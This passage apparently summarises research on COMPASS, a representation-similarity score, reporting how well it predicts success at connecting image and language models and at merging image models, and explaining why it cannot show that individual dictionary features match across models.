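Gröger and colleagues first connected image models to language models with a small trained adapter and tested how often each combination matched a photograph to its caption. Across 72 pairs of models, COMPASS correlated with success at 0.90 on one dataset and 0.91 on another, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for a common measure of overall geometry. They also merged pairs of image models that had started out identical and then been trained on different tasks, by averaging their weights. Across 392 merges, COMPASS correlated with success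 at 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the geometry measure.

These predictions are useful, but the score doesn't measure one fixed property. The ceiling for connecting image and language models is higher when the image model's type of training tends to produce more overlap with language models, while the ceiling for merging is higher when the type of training produces less overlap with other types.

COMPASS also can't show whether any particular feature has a counterpart in another model. Rotating all of one model's activations, or replacing its dictionary with a completely different one, would leave every list of neighbours unchanged. So two models could have a high score even if none of the latents in their dictionaries matched. A feature might also transfer well between two models with a low score.
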